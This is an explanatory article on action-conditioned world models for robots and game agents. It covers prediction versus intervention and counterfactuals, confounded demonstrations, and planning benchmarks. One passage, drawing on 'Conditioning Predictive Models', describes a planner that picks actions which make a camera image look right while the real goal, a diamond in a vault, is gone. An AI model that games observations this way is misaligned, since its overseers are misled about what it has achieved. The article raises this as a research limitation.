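# Action-conditioned world models and planning in embodied agents

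## Agents, observations and predicting what comes next

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time. Engineers build these models for embodied agents, which are systems such as robot arms, self-driving cars and video game characters that sense a physical or simulated environment and act in it. An action-conditioned world model takes a proposed action as input and predicts its result, so an agent can use it to compare actions before taking any of them.

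Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes its use for dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that produce observations and actions together, and adopts a definition wide enough to include them all. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a model that generates plausible video qualifies only if it captures how the robot's actions change the future, in a form that helps the robot decide what to do. The difference is partly verbal, but it matters because most video generators learn from footage with no record of anyone's actions, which is abundant, whereas recordings that include actions are scarce.

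### The loop between agent and environment

In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had ten robot arms push objects around in bins 50,000 times. Five times a second, an arm received a new target position for its gripper and moved towards it while a camera recorded the bin. This is the basic loop in which an agent receives an observation, acts, and receives a new observation that depends partly on its action.

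The standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At time t the environment is in a state s_t, which covers everything relevant to what happens next. The agent receives an observation o_t and performs an action a_t. Two probability rules then govern the step:

s_{t+1} ~ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

o_{t+1} ~ p(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1})

The first rule produces the world's next state, and the second produces the sensor readings. The agent has no direct access to s_t, only to its history h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), the record of its observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that takes this history and a task and gives either an action or a probability for each possible action.

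Recorded data also come from a policy, called the behaviour policy, which is whatever person, robot or program chose the actions. Finn and Levine's robot arms picked their gripper targets at random. In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015) recorded games played by a trained network, which they forced to act at random 30 per cent of the time.

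*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes video as a partial and lossy trace of a hidden world. A frame captures only what is visible from the camera's position, and limited resolution and compression discard more, so two different states of the world can produce the same image. A still image of a rolling ball does not show its speed, which is why Finn and Levine gave their model two successive frames. In the Atari game Space Invaders, the enemies hold their positions and then move after nine steps. A network that saw only the last four frames failed to predict the move, while a network with a running memory did better.

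Longer memory does not solve every problem. In one of Finn and Levine's trials, the arm was supposed to leave a can alone, but it passed in front of the can, the tracking software lost the right spot, and the arm later hit the can. In another, the model incorrectly estimated the mass of an empty bottle, which slid along with the arm instead of turning. An agent can work out an object's speed from a few more frames, but video of an untouched bottle may contain no information about its weight.

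In principle an agent deals with this by keeping a belief state, p(s_t | h_t), which gives a probability for every state compatible with its history. To update the belief, the agent first applies the transition rule for the action it has just taken to the old belief, which gives a forecast. It then multiplies each state's forecast probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter computes this update exactly. Nobody can write down the transition rule or the observation probabilities for a cluttered kitchen seen through a camera, so the agent's designers have to learn an approximation from data.

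### What a video generator learns from recordings

Ordinary videos are the most plentiful data. A passive predictor trained on them learns the distribution P(x_future | x_past), the probability of each possible continuation given the frames so far. Training needs no human labels because a recording can be split at any moment, with the earlier frames as input and the later frames as the correct answer. The network is then adjusted to assign a higher probability to the real continuation.

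Current generators approximate this distribution in several ways. An autoregressive model divides the video into ordered units and predicts each unit from the ones before it. A diffusion model is trained to identify random noise that has been added to real clips. To generate a video, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt or some earlier frames. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains a network to give the direction in which a noisy sample should move to become a realistic one. When a model repeatedly feeds its own predictions back in as input, it produces a rollout, a predicted future of several steps. Oh and colleagues obtained reasonable-looking rollouts of 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game.

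Models trained to predict video at this scale learn more than texture. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), large generators have learned to produce videos consistent with gravity, collisions and the persistence of objects without explicit instruction in physics. Training would encourage this because a ball that rolls behind a box usually comes out on the other side, and a network that lost track of the ball while it was hidden would assign a low probability to what the recordings contain.

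It is harder to establish how far the regularities go. Wang and colleagues point out that a generated apple may fall because the model has learned the scene's dynamics or merely because the text prompt mentioned falling. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence from world consistency, which viewers tend to confuse. A video is temporally coherent if neighbouring frames fit each other, and world-consistent if some possible course of events could have produced the whole video. For example, a video can look smooth from frame to frame even if a room's layout changes between two visits in a way no real room's would. A hard cut in a film is jarring but still world-consistent. Smoothness is therefore weak evidence that a generator has captured a world. Better evidence comes from returning to a place, hiding an object and uncovering it again, or intervening in the scene.

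Control engineers start from the other end. They pick a few variables that together fix the condition of a system, such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum, and derive from physics how those variables respond to a control input. Wang and colleagues write the learned version of this scheme as

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)

where A_t is the action and S_t is the model's internal summary of the world, which may be incomplete. Compared with P(x_future | x_past), the equation has a place for the action, and that changes the modelling problem considerably. It also has an explicit state, a summary meant to make the rest of the past unnecessary.

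Most video generators have no such summary. They use the sequence of earlier frames as the state, so the state and the memory and computation it requires grow with every frame, and scenes often fail to persist over long videos. Many also generate all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can depend on later frames as well as earlier ones. This works for a finished clip but suits an agent poorly, because the agent needs the next frame before it has chosen its later actions.

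### Pixels or a compact code

A model can predict the next picture or a compact representation of it. Hou and colleagues credit visual prediction with preserving richer detail about space, time and interaction, and people can see errors in the output. But predicting pictures is much harder, and the usual error measures weight every pixel equally. Oh and colleagues found that their models had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders because a missing bullet adds almost nothing to the squared error. They also trained a comparison network without the action input, which failed to predict the object the player controls. In every game but one, its average error was still not much worse, because that object fills so little of the screen.

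The alternative is to compress each observation before predicting the next. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a variational autoencoder to compress each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers, from which a decoder could roughly rebuild the frame. A second, recurrent network then predicted a probability distribution for the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory of earlier steps. Rollouts in this compressed space take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate images, but they can lose details that the compression drops. In a second game, a version of the shooter Doom, the 64-number code did not reliably preserve the number of monsters across the room.

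*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this design memoryless because the encoder handles each frame in isolation, so the recurrent network has to hold any information about motion. In the racing task, adding the recurrent memory raised a simple policy's average score from 632 to 906, above the 900 points at which the benchmark counts as solved. Without that memory, the simple policy saw only the code of the current frame and wobbled off sharp corners. A somewhat larger policy with the same input reached 788.

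The recurrent state-space model behind the Dreamer family of agents, as *DreamTest* (2026) describes it, keeps a running memory and a random component. During training, one part of the network infers the random component with the help of the current observation, and another learns to predict it without that observation. The model uses only the second part for a rollout, so it can follow a sequence of actions through many steps without new camera input.

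When a model predicts compact representations instead of pixels, the encoder can make prediction easier by discarding information the agent needs. Suppose the encoder maps every history to the same constant c. The model then predicts the next code with zero error, but the agent cannot tell a cup on the table from a cup on the floor. Zhu uses this case to show that accurate prediction in a learned representation proves nothing on its own. Milder versions are probably more troublesome in practice, since an encoder may keep what is easy to predict, such as a static wall, and discard the small moving object that matters for the task.

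Researchers call the extreme case collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it. Dreamer and its predecessor PlaNet require that the picture can be reconstructed from the code. LeWorldModel, a recent system that predicts codes without reconstructing images, pushes the codes towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution so that they cannot all be the same. Other methods train the code to predict rewards, which ties it to the task and presumably makes it less useful for a different one. All of these methods are meant to achieve what Zhu calls control sufficiency, which means that an agent that sees only the code can do as well as the best agent that sees the full history. This standard is clear but hard to check on a real robot, because nobody knows how well the best agent would do.

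The two approaches overlap, since most large video generators also work on compressed codes internally. Wu and colleagues still class these generators as predictors of observations because the codes retain fine visual detail and are meant to be decoded into video.

### The idea of a mental sandbox

The idea that a mind might try out actions internally is much older than the machines built to do it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back. This is how an engineer can learn that a bridge will bear a train without building a series of test bridges. An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could test alternatives and react to dangers before they arose. Such a model need not look like its object.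 Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys, looked nothing like a tide but combined oscillations in the right way. Craik also expected every such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

Around 1990, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, in which an agent learns alternately from the world and from a learned model of it, and tested it on a navigation task. In 2015, Oh and colleagues extended action-conditioned prediction to full Atari frames. A year later, Finn and Levine used video prediction to choose a real robot arm's pushes, predicting 64-by-64-pixel frames about 800 milliseconds ahead. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a policy for the game Doom entirely in rollouts from a learned model. After they tuned the randomness of the generated game, their best version survived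 about 1,100 time steps on average in the real game, where 750 counted as success. Their complete agent for a separate racing task had fewer than five million parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first training inside a model to work at scale from pixels, and traces the design to a proposal Schmidhuber made in 1990.

Today's large video generators, such as Sora, Veo and Seedance 2.0, were first developed to make convincing video, and control came later. Wu and colleagues classify current models by how they can be controlled. Some take no actions. Others, such as the driving model Vista, receive a whole sequence of actions before the rollout begins. Interactive models such as Genie 2 accept a new input at each step, so whoever is controlling the model can respond to what it has just produced.

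## What changes when the action becomes an input

A model that takes an action as input can estimate what will follow if the agent takes that action. This is not enough to work out what would have followed in some past event if the agent had acted differently. These are two separate questions, and ordinary forecasting is a third. Let s be the current state, s' the next state and a an action.

Prediction, P(s' | s): what will probably come next, given how whoever is in control usually behaves?

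Intervention, P(s' | s, do(a)): what will probably come next if the agent performs a, whatever it would otherwise have done?

When an agent has performed a in state s and s' followed, the counterfactual distribution P(s'_{a'} | s, a, s') describes what would have followed in that same event if the agent had performed a' instead.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) derives prediction, intervention and counterfactuals from one equation, s' = F(s, a, ε), in which ε stands for every hidden influence on the outcome, such as a gust of wind. Prediction averages over both the action and ε. An intervention fixes the action and averages over ε. A counterfactual changes the action but keeps the ε that actually occurred. An agent that sees only part of the state has to use its history h in place of s, so ε also includes anything the agent can't determine from that history, such as the weight of an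 object it hasn't touched.

### Averaging over someone else's choices

A passive predictor has no action input, but somebody's actions still shaped its training data. If the behaviour policy chose action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the predictor learns

P(s' | s) = Σ_a P(s' | s, a) π(a | s).

This is true even of a model that receives every past action, as long as its input leaves out the action about to happen.

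Take a cup that is heavy or light with equal probability and looks the same either way. A gentle push topples a heavy cup with probability 0.1 and a light one with probability 0.9. Without a push, the cup stands. The effect of a push is therefore

P(fall | do(push)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50.

Suppose the recordings come from a room where someone pushes the cup at random in 20 per cent of cases. The passive forecast is

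P(fall) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10.

A forecast that a cup has a 0.10 chance of falling is correct for the room in the training footage, where a person sometimes pushes it. The same forecast is too low for a robot that always pushes the cup and too high for one that never does. More footage of the room would not fix either error, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.10. A video generator trained on this footage would show a fall in about one clip in ten, and each of those clips would also have to show a push, because the generator has to sample the person's behaviour along with the cup's.

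An engineer can't work out the effect of a push from the forecast of 0.10 alone, even knowing that people push the cup 20 per cent of the time. Pushes might topple half the cups, with the others never falling. They might make no difference to cups that fall 10 per cent of the time anyway, or they might prevent every fall among cups that would otherwise fall 12.5 per cent of the time. If the engineer instead knows the probability of a fall for each action, the formula gives the forecast for any policy.

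A network with an action input may still ignore it. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in some state, then P(s' | s) and P(s' | s, a) are equal there for the recorded action, and a network that ignores the action fits the data just as well. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found signs of this in models trained on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. In the expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. When the researchers supplied other actions there, the predictions changed less than they should have. A model trained on these recordings also did badly on a variant in which the agent has to avoid the block. That variant requires only familiar movements, but the recordings lacked coverage of the relevant combinations of position and action.

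### Setting the action from outside

The "do" in do(a) is there because an action can also be a clue. Someone who knows more than the camera shows may choose an action for a reason, and the choice then reveals something about the hidden state. In Zhu's formula for an action-conditioned model, the average over hidden states uses the probabilities p(s_t | h_t, a_t), which include whatever the action reveals. An intervention requires p(s_t | h_t) instead, because an action set from outside reveals nothing. With w for the cup's weight,

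P(fall | h, do(push)) = Σ_w P(fall | w, push) P(w | h).

In the room with random pushes, the two calculations agree. According to *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on world models for robot manipulation, they agree whenever the model's history contains everything the behaviour policy used. They would differ if people mostly pushed cups they had felt to be light, because weight would then be a confounder.

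Most plans involve more than one action. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, therefore define an action-conditioned model over a whole sequence. Leaving out rewards, it predicts

p(z_{t+1:t+H} | h_t, a_{t:t+H−1}),

where z is whatever description of the world the model uses and H is the number of steps.

The cup example shows why the model needs to keep track of earlier steps in its own rollout. Suppose the plan is to push gently and, if the cup still stands, to push gently again, with the two outcomes independent given the cup's weight. A model that treated the second push like the first would predict a fall with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But a cup that survives the first push is heavy with probability 0.9, so the second push topples it with probability only 0.18. The correct probability of a fall over the whole plan is 0.59. A model can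 therefore predict single pushes correctly and still greatly overestimate the chance that two pushes topple the cup.

### One past event, a different action

Researchers in this field use the word "counterfactual" in different ways. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses it for a planner's comparison of two possible actions. Neither action has happened yet, so under the definitions above this is a comparison of two interventions. Developers of driving models use it for videos of unusual manoeuvres. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) object that such videos answer a different question from the counterfactual one.

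In one example, a car approaches an intersection, and a red car then comes out of a side street. An investigator might want to know what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new trajectory and the video up to the intersection. The model then generates a reasonable future without the red car, because nothing in its input indicated that a car was coming. The investigator wants p(Y_{a'} | H, F⁺), where H is the shared history, F⁺ is the video of what happened next, and Y_{a'} is the video that the new trajectory a' would have produced. The usual method provides p(Y | H, a') instead.

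The standard way to compute a counterfactual has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the hidden circumstances from the observed outcome. The second is to replace the action, and the third is to predict the result of the new action in those circumstances.

For the cup, add a hard shove, which topples a heavy cup with probability 0.6 and a light one always. Before anyone has touched the cup,

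P(fall | do(shove)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80.

Now suppose that someone gave the cup a gentle push and it stood. Would a shove have toppled it? Nine out of ten heavy cups survive a gentle push and only one in ten light cups does, so this cup is heavy with probability 0.9. If the remaining chance is independent across actions, the answer is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

But perhaps the remaining chance is not independent. Whether a heavy cup tips may depend on exactly where it stands on an uneven table, and that would affect a push and a shove alike. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides both. A heavy cup falls to a push if the number is below 0.1 and to a shove if it is below 0.6. Since the push failed, the number was at least 0.1, and a shove would have toppled the heavy cup with probability 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The answer is then

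0.9 × (0.5 / 0.9) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.60.

Recordings of single outcomes cannot show which answer is right, because a cup receives either a push or a shove at any one moment, and the two assumptions imply the same outcome frequencies for each action. Other assumptions also fit the recordings. Someone who knows how often each kind of cup falls can only narrow the answer to between 0.60 and 0.70, or to between 0.60 and 1 if they know only the overall rates of 0.50 and 0.80.

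A robot about to shove the same cup has an easier problem. If chance affects each attempt independently, the probability of a fall is 0.64, and an action-conditioned model can learn this from recordings of repeated attempts. With an up-to-date history, the robot can plan its next action by predicting only the effects of interventions. People need counterfactuals to analyze past events, for example to decide whether a failure came from a bad decision or bad luck.

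*Counterfactual World Models* proves the general result that two mechanisms can have the same distribution of outcomes for every action and still differ in what would have happened in a particular event. In its simplest example, U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and action a produces the outcome U. Action a' also produces U in one world, but produces 1 − U in another. The outcomes of both actions are uniformly distributed in both worlds, so no amount of data on single outcomes can distinguish the worlds. But if a produced 0.9, then a' would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

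A counterfactual requires the joint distribution of outcomes under all the actions, but an ordinary world model learns only a separate distribution for each action. A better generator does not supply the joint distribution. Nor does finding the random noise that would have produced the observed video and running the generator again with the same noise and a different action. Training ensures that the noise yields the right mix of outcomes for each action, but it does not determine which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under another. Relabelling the noise separately for each action therefore changes the counterfactuals without changing any forecast. *WhatIf* reaches the same conclusion for robot manipulation.

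In a simulator, the operator can save the complete state and run it forward twice with different actions, as *Do-JEPA* does to produce training data. Zhang and colleagues did the same in the driving simulator CARLA to obtain the true video of what would have happened on a different trajectory. They tested two driving models, one diffusion and one autoregressive, and both failed to match that video when given only the history and the new trajectory. They then estimated the distance of every point in the observed video, redrew those points from the new camera position, and had the model fill in only what the original camera had not seen. This recovered much more of the missing events without retraining.

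However, their test leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The surrounding traffic followed a fixed script whatever the first car did, so there was no randomness left to match across actions. The researchers defend the fixed script as reasonable for the first second or so after a change of action, before other drivers have had time to react.

### Borrowing the disturbance from what happened

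When the data cannot identify a counterfactual, an assumption about the mechanism has to fill the gap. *Counterfactual World Models* takes one from physics. Its main example is a boat that chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. Let z be the model's representation of the current observation, z' the representation of what was observed next, and μ(z, a) the model's average prediction for action a. The estimate for a different action a' is

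z'(a') = z' + μ(z, a') − μ(z, a).

Suppose the model predicts that an eastward heading will take the boat 10 metres east, but the boat ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south. The current evidently carried it 3 metres south. If the model predicts 10 metres north for a northward heading, subtracting this drift gives a corrected estimate of 7 metres north. The estimate combines the observed effect of the current with the predicted effect of changing the heading. The correction needs no retraining or data on paired outcomes.

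The correction is exact if the outcome is the sum of one part that depends on the action and another that depends on the disturbance. Under the paper's physical assumption that action and disturbance act as separate forces, this is nearly true over short times. In a short time h, the motor and the current each move the boat by an amount proportional to h. The motor can change the effect of the current only by taking the boat to a place where the current is different. That difference is proportional to h and acts for a time h, so the interaction is proportional to h². As a share of the variance that the disturbance causes, the error of the correction also shrinks in proportion to h². No other method that uses the same information can guarantee a faster rate for every system of this kind.

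In simulator tests of the correction, models predicted physical quantities such as positions and joint angles from images. The score was explained variance, the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions accounted for. In four simulators, which included a robot hand, a robot arm and a liquid-transport task, ordinary action-conditioned models explained 38–46 per cent without the correction and 86–96 per cent with it. A predictor with access to the true simulator and its full starting state, but not to the observed outcome, explained about 50 per cent. Repeating the observed outcome did worse than this predictor, and using an outcome from a different event in the correction removed all of the benefit.

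These gains depend partly on the test design. The researchers adjusted the simulators so that the hidden disturbance caused about half of the variation, which no predictor can explain without seeing the outcome. The gains would be smaller in a calmer environment. The best figures also required a separate component, trained on frames with known positions and angles, that converts image features into physical quantities. Without it, the correction still reached 73–94 per cent in these four simulators, but in a fifth, which simulated an underwater vehicle, it gave little or no advantage until the researchers collected much more data.

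The correction fails when the effects of the disturbance and the action are not additive. A typical case is a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command, so the shortfall grows with the command. With such a fault in the robot hand, the corrected model explained at most 11 per cent of the variance, against 41–42 per cent for the uncorrected one. Contact is another case, because the disturbance can determine whether a pusher touches a block at all. For the block's velocity, the correction did worse than no correction, even with exact average predictions from the simulator. The correction also fails on raw pixels, where adding the difference between two average images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat.

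The correction also fails in the cup example, where a fall counts as 1 and a standing cup as 0. If a gentle push left the cup standing, the correction gives 0 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 as the probability that a shove would have knocked it over, which is half the lowest value consistent with the data. If the gentle push knocked the cup over, the correction gives 1.30, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

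If recorded outcomes scatter more widely after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command, which is a warning that the correction may be unsafe. An even scatter doesn't show that the correction is safe, because the worlds with U and 1 − U both have even scatter. To be confident that it is safe, an engineer needs to know how the disturbance enters the system, have a simulator, or try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

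The corrected predictions were also tested in a task called hindsight planning. After observing one event, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. The planner using the corrected predictions succeeded in 35–69 per cent of events, compared with 14–23 per cent for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome. This tests diagnosis more than control, because a real robot cannot go back and act again in the same event. When a fault persisted over three consecutive steps, the correction raised success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. It made little difference when each step brought a new disturbance, and it lowered success by 4–15 percentage points when there was no disturbance.

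### Asking for success and choosing an action

A generator that accepts a goal as a prompt suggests a shortcut. An engineer could ask it for futures in which the robot succeeds and have the robot copy the action they contain. By Bayes' rule, the actions in those futures follow the distribution

P(a | h, goal) = π(a | h) P(goal | h, a) / P(goal | h).

The behaviour policy π is still in the formula, so an action can appear often in futures that reach the goal because it works or because people often do it. Suppose the goal is to topple the cup, and the recordings contain a gentle push in 18 per cent of cases, a shove in 2 per cent and no contact in the rest. Of the futures in which the cup falls, 85 per cent show a gentle push and 15 per cent a shove. An agent that compared interventions would find that the cup falls with probability 0.50 after a gentle push and 0.80 after a shove, and would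 choose the shove. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between policies that generate a future typical of the recorded behaviour and decode its action, and policies that compare candidate actions by their predicted consequences.

Copying the actions that led to success is still better than copying all the recordings. A robot that drew its actions from the distribution above would topple the cup about 55 per cent of the time, whereas the people in the recordings did so about 11 per cent of the time. For a single decision like this one, the improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates under the behaviour policy divided by their average. It is never negative, but it is small when the recorded actions all work about equally well. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026)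 likewise finds that the method improves a policy conservatively, provided that "success" matches the objective by which people judge the agent.

A model that generates actions to match a requested total reward can choose badly when the reward depends partly on luck. Suppose one action always earns 1 point, while a gamble earns 3 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns only 0.3 points on average, but every recorded episode that earned 3 points contains it, so a model asked for a 3-point episode will gamble. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a small gambling problem like this to show that Decision Transformer, a model of this kind, would fail even with infinite data.

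The problem is that conditioning on an outcome also changes what the model infers about the past. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe this effect in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which discusses how to use large language models safely. If we learn that someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it becomes likely that the treasure was already there yesterday. Similarly, the cup is light in 90 per cent of the futures in which a gentle push topples it. But the robot's own cup is still light with probability 0.5, and conditioning the model on success does not change that.

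A model conditioned on a rarer outcome is likely to infer a stranger cause. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on the observation that a particular person has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Similarly, conditioning a robot's model on a success that is rare in the recordings is likely to produce futures in which hidden conditions happened to be favourable. Those futures are little help in choosing an action under ordinary conditions.

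Hubinger and colleagues also point out that users can condition such a model only on observations, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, not on the diamond actually being there. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, will produce tools for intervening directly in a model's understanding of the world. Adding an action input does not remove the restriction to observations, so a planner that picks the action with the best predicted camera image may pick one that makes the image look right while the diamond is gone.

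## Why recorded actions may not reveal what actions do

Designers usually train an action-conditioned model on recorded examples, each containing a history h, the action a that someone took next, and the outcome s' that followed. Training teaches the model to give the recorded outcomes higher probability, so with enough data its predictions approach P(s' | h, a), the frequency of each outcome among recorded cases with that history and action. An agent comparing actions needs P(s' | h, do(a)), the probability of each outcome if it intervenes to take action a after history h. The two can differ, and lowering the training error does not bring them closer, because the error depends only on the recorded cases.

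### When recorded frequencies give the effect of an action

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* gives three conditions under which the two distributions are equal. The first, consistency, is that a recorded action has the same result as it would have had if the agent had taken it in the same circumstances. A log of commanded gripper positions would violate this condition if the agent's motors followed commands less closely than the demonstrator's did.

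The second condition, exchangeability, is that no confounder remains once the history is known, so the demonstrator's choice carries no further information about what each action would lead to. The third, positivity, requires coverage, meaning that in every history where a planner will evaluate an action, the behaviour policy must sometimes take that action.

Exchangeability holds if the model's history contains everything the behaviour policy used to choose actions, so whether the same recordings are confounded can depend on the model. If a person remembers where an object rolled a minute ago and the model sees only the last three frames, that memory is a confounder. An engineer can check coverage, at least roughly, by counting cases, but confounding is harder to detect because the variable that causes it is missing from the data.

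### A demonstrator who knows more than the camera shows

Take the cup that is heavy or light with equal probability, and suppose that the demonstrator feels its weight before deciding. The demonstrator pushes 90 per cent of the heavy cups and 10 per cent of the light ones. Nine out of ten pushed cups are then heavy, so the recordings show a fall after

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

of the pushes. A robot that pushed every cup would topple 50 per cent of them. A demonstrator with the opposite habit would produce the opposite error, with falls after 82 per cent of pushes.

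Confounding can also make the less effective of two actions look more effective. Suppose the demonstrator always acts, and gives 90 per cent of heavy cups a hard shove and 90 per cent of light cups a gentle push. In the recordings, pushes topple 82 per cent of cups and shoves only 64 per cent. Pushing every cup would topple 50 per cent of them, whereas shoving every cup would topple 80 per cent. A planner that used the model to knock a cup over would therefore choose a push, although a shove would be more likely to work.

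In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) constructed an example of this problem in the Atari game Pong. They recorded games played by a strong network that could see the whole screen, then gave a learner those recordings with the opponent and the score hidden. The strong network tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and unable to return it. Centre shots therefore look more effective than they are to a learner that can't see the opponent.

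The researchers trained a standard deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action, on these recordings. It scored −20.8, where −21 means losing every point. However, a Q-network that practised in the masked game, with no demonstrator to confound it, also scored −20.8 after the same million steps. The experiment clearly illustrates how confounding arises, but the low score may be due as much to the difficulty of the masked game as to confounding.

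Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention drivers who brake because of unrecorded road or weather conditions that also make accidents more likely. A model trained on such data could associate braking with crashes. Action codes inferred from unlabelled video have a related problem. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) points out that they can encode background changes that no robot command controls.

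More recordings of the same kind do not help. In the first cup example, the demonstrator pushes half the cups, and 18 per cent of those fall. The data would be the same if all cups were alike and any push toppled 18 per cent of them. But an imposed push would topple 50 per cent of cups in the original example and only 18 per cent in this alternative. *On the Capability Separation* proves a stronger result for a family of environments with two actions. Any learner restricted to recordings, even unlimited ones, will fall short of the best policy in at least one of these environments. If the learner can act, one informative trial can be enough to find the best policy in every environment in the family.

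### Actions that follow from the situation

Adding the demonstrator's private knowledge to the model's input removes the confounding but can make coverage worse. If the demonstrator pushes only heavy cups, a model that is given the weight has no examples of pushing light ones. The demonstrator's action becomes more predictable as the input includes more of the reasons for it, and in the extreme case each history appears with only one action.

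If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a network that ignores its action input can fit recordings of that expert perfectly. But if two actions have different results in some state, the network must be wrong about at least one of them. As Nam and colleagues point out, low error on further recordings of the same expert therefore can't show whether a network models the environment or the expert's habits.

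Nam and colleagues tested for this by training models on recordings of four simulated tasks and evaluating them on eight variants with the same physics but different goals.

- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a narrow gap between two rooms. In the variant TR-Route, it follows a triangular route instead.
- In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The variants are to stay away from the block (Avoid-T), to turn it so that it forms a plus sign with the target (Stack-T), and to push it from the target towards a corner (Antigoal).
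- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. The variants are to move around the box without touching the peg (Avoid-Peg) and to pull the peg out (Extract-Peg).
- In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it. The variants are to move the arm alone (Cube-Hop) and to grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces (Cube-Diagonal).

The variants were meant to combine familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. The researchers checked that each quantity, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, stayed within its range in the training data, except for angles that wrap around. They also required at least 95 per cent of the values to pass each of two statistical tests, one measuring distance from the training average and the other measuring how common similar values were in training. Every variant passed these checks, which treated each quantity separately.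 The researchers then used the full combination of action and state to estimate how much of each variant the training recordings covered.

Five of the models worked from images. Three simpler predictors received the true state, such as exact positions and angles, which removes any error in interpreting images. A planner used each model to search for actions that would reach a goal within 50 steps. Each goal was taken from 25 steps ahead in a recorded episode. The table shows the planner's success rates in per cent, with the range across the three predictors in the last column.

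| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| Push-T | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Antigoal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
| Insert-Peg | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
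| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| Cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

Avoid-T has the most striking drops in success, but models ignoring actions probably doesn't fully explain them, because the true-state predictors trained on the same expert's behaviour and almost never failed. Nam and colleagues suggest that new combinations of familiar positions also produce images unlike those in training, which the encoder may misread. Average prediction error did not track the drops well. Over five steps, the image models' errors on Avoid-T were between 0.7 and 1.6 times their errors on Push-T, and the two models with lower errors on Avoid-T, DriftWorld and IRASim, never succeeded there.

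The Sensorimotor World Model did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T. Its training includes an inverse dynamics model, which has to recover the action from two successive codes, so the codes must retain what the action changed. This may explain the result on Avoid-T, although the model also received one frame of history while the others received three. Its score still fell from 85 to 32 per cent on Stack-T.

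Tasks that involve contact were harder even with the true state. On Stack-T, the five-step errors of the true-state predictors were 70 to 476 times those on Push-T. The ratios are large partly because the Push-T errors were tiny, but planning also got worse. According to the researchers, an action in free space moves an agent in much the same way wherever it is, so a model can combine what it has learned separately about positions and actions. When the agent touches a block, the result depends on the position, the angle and the action together.

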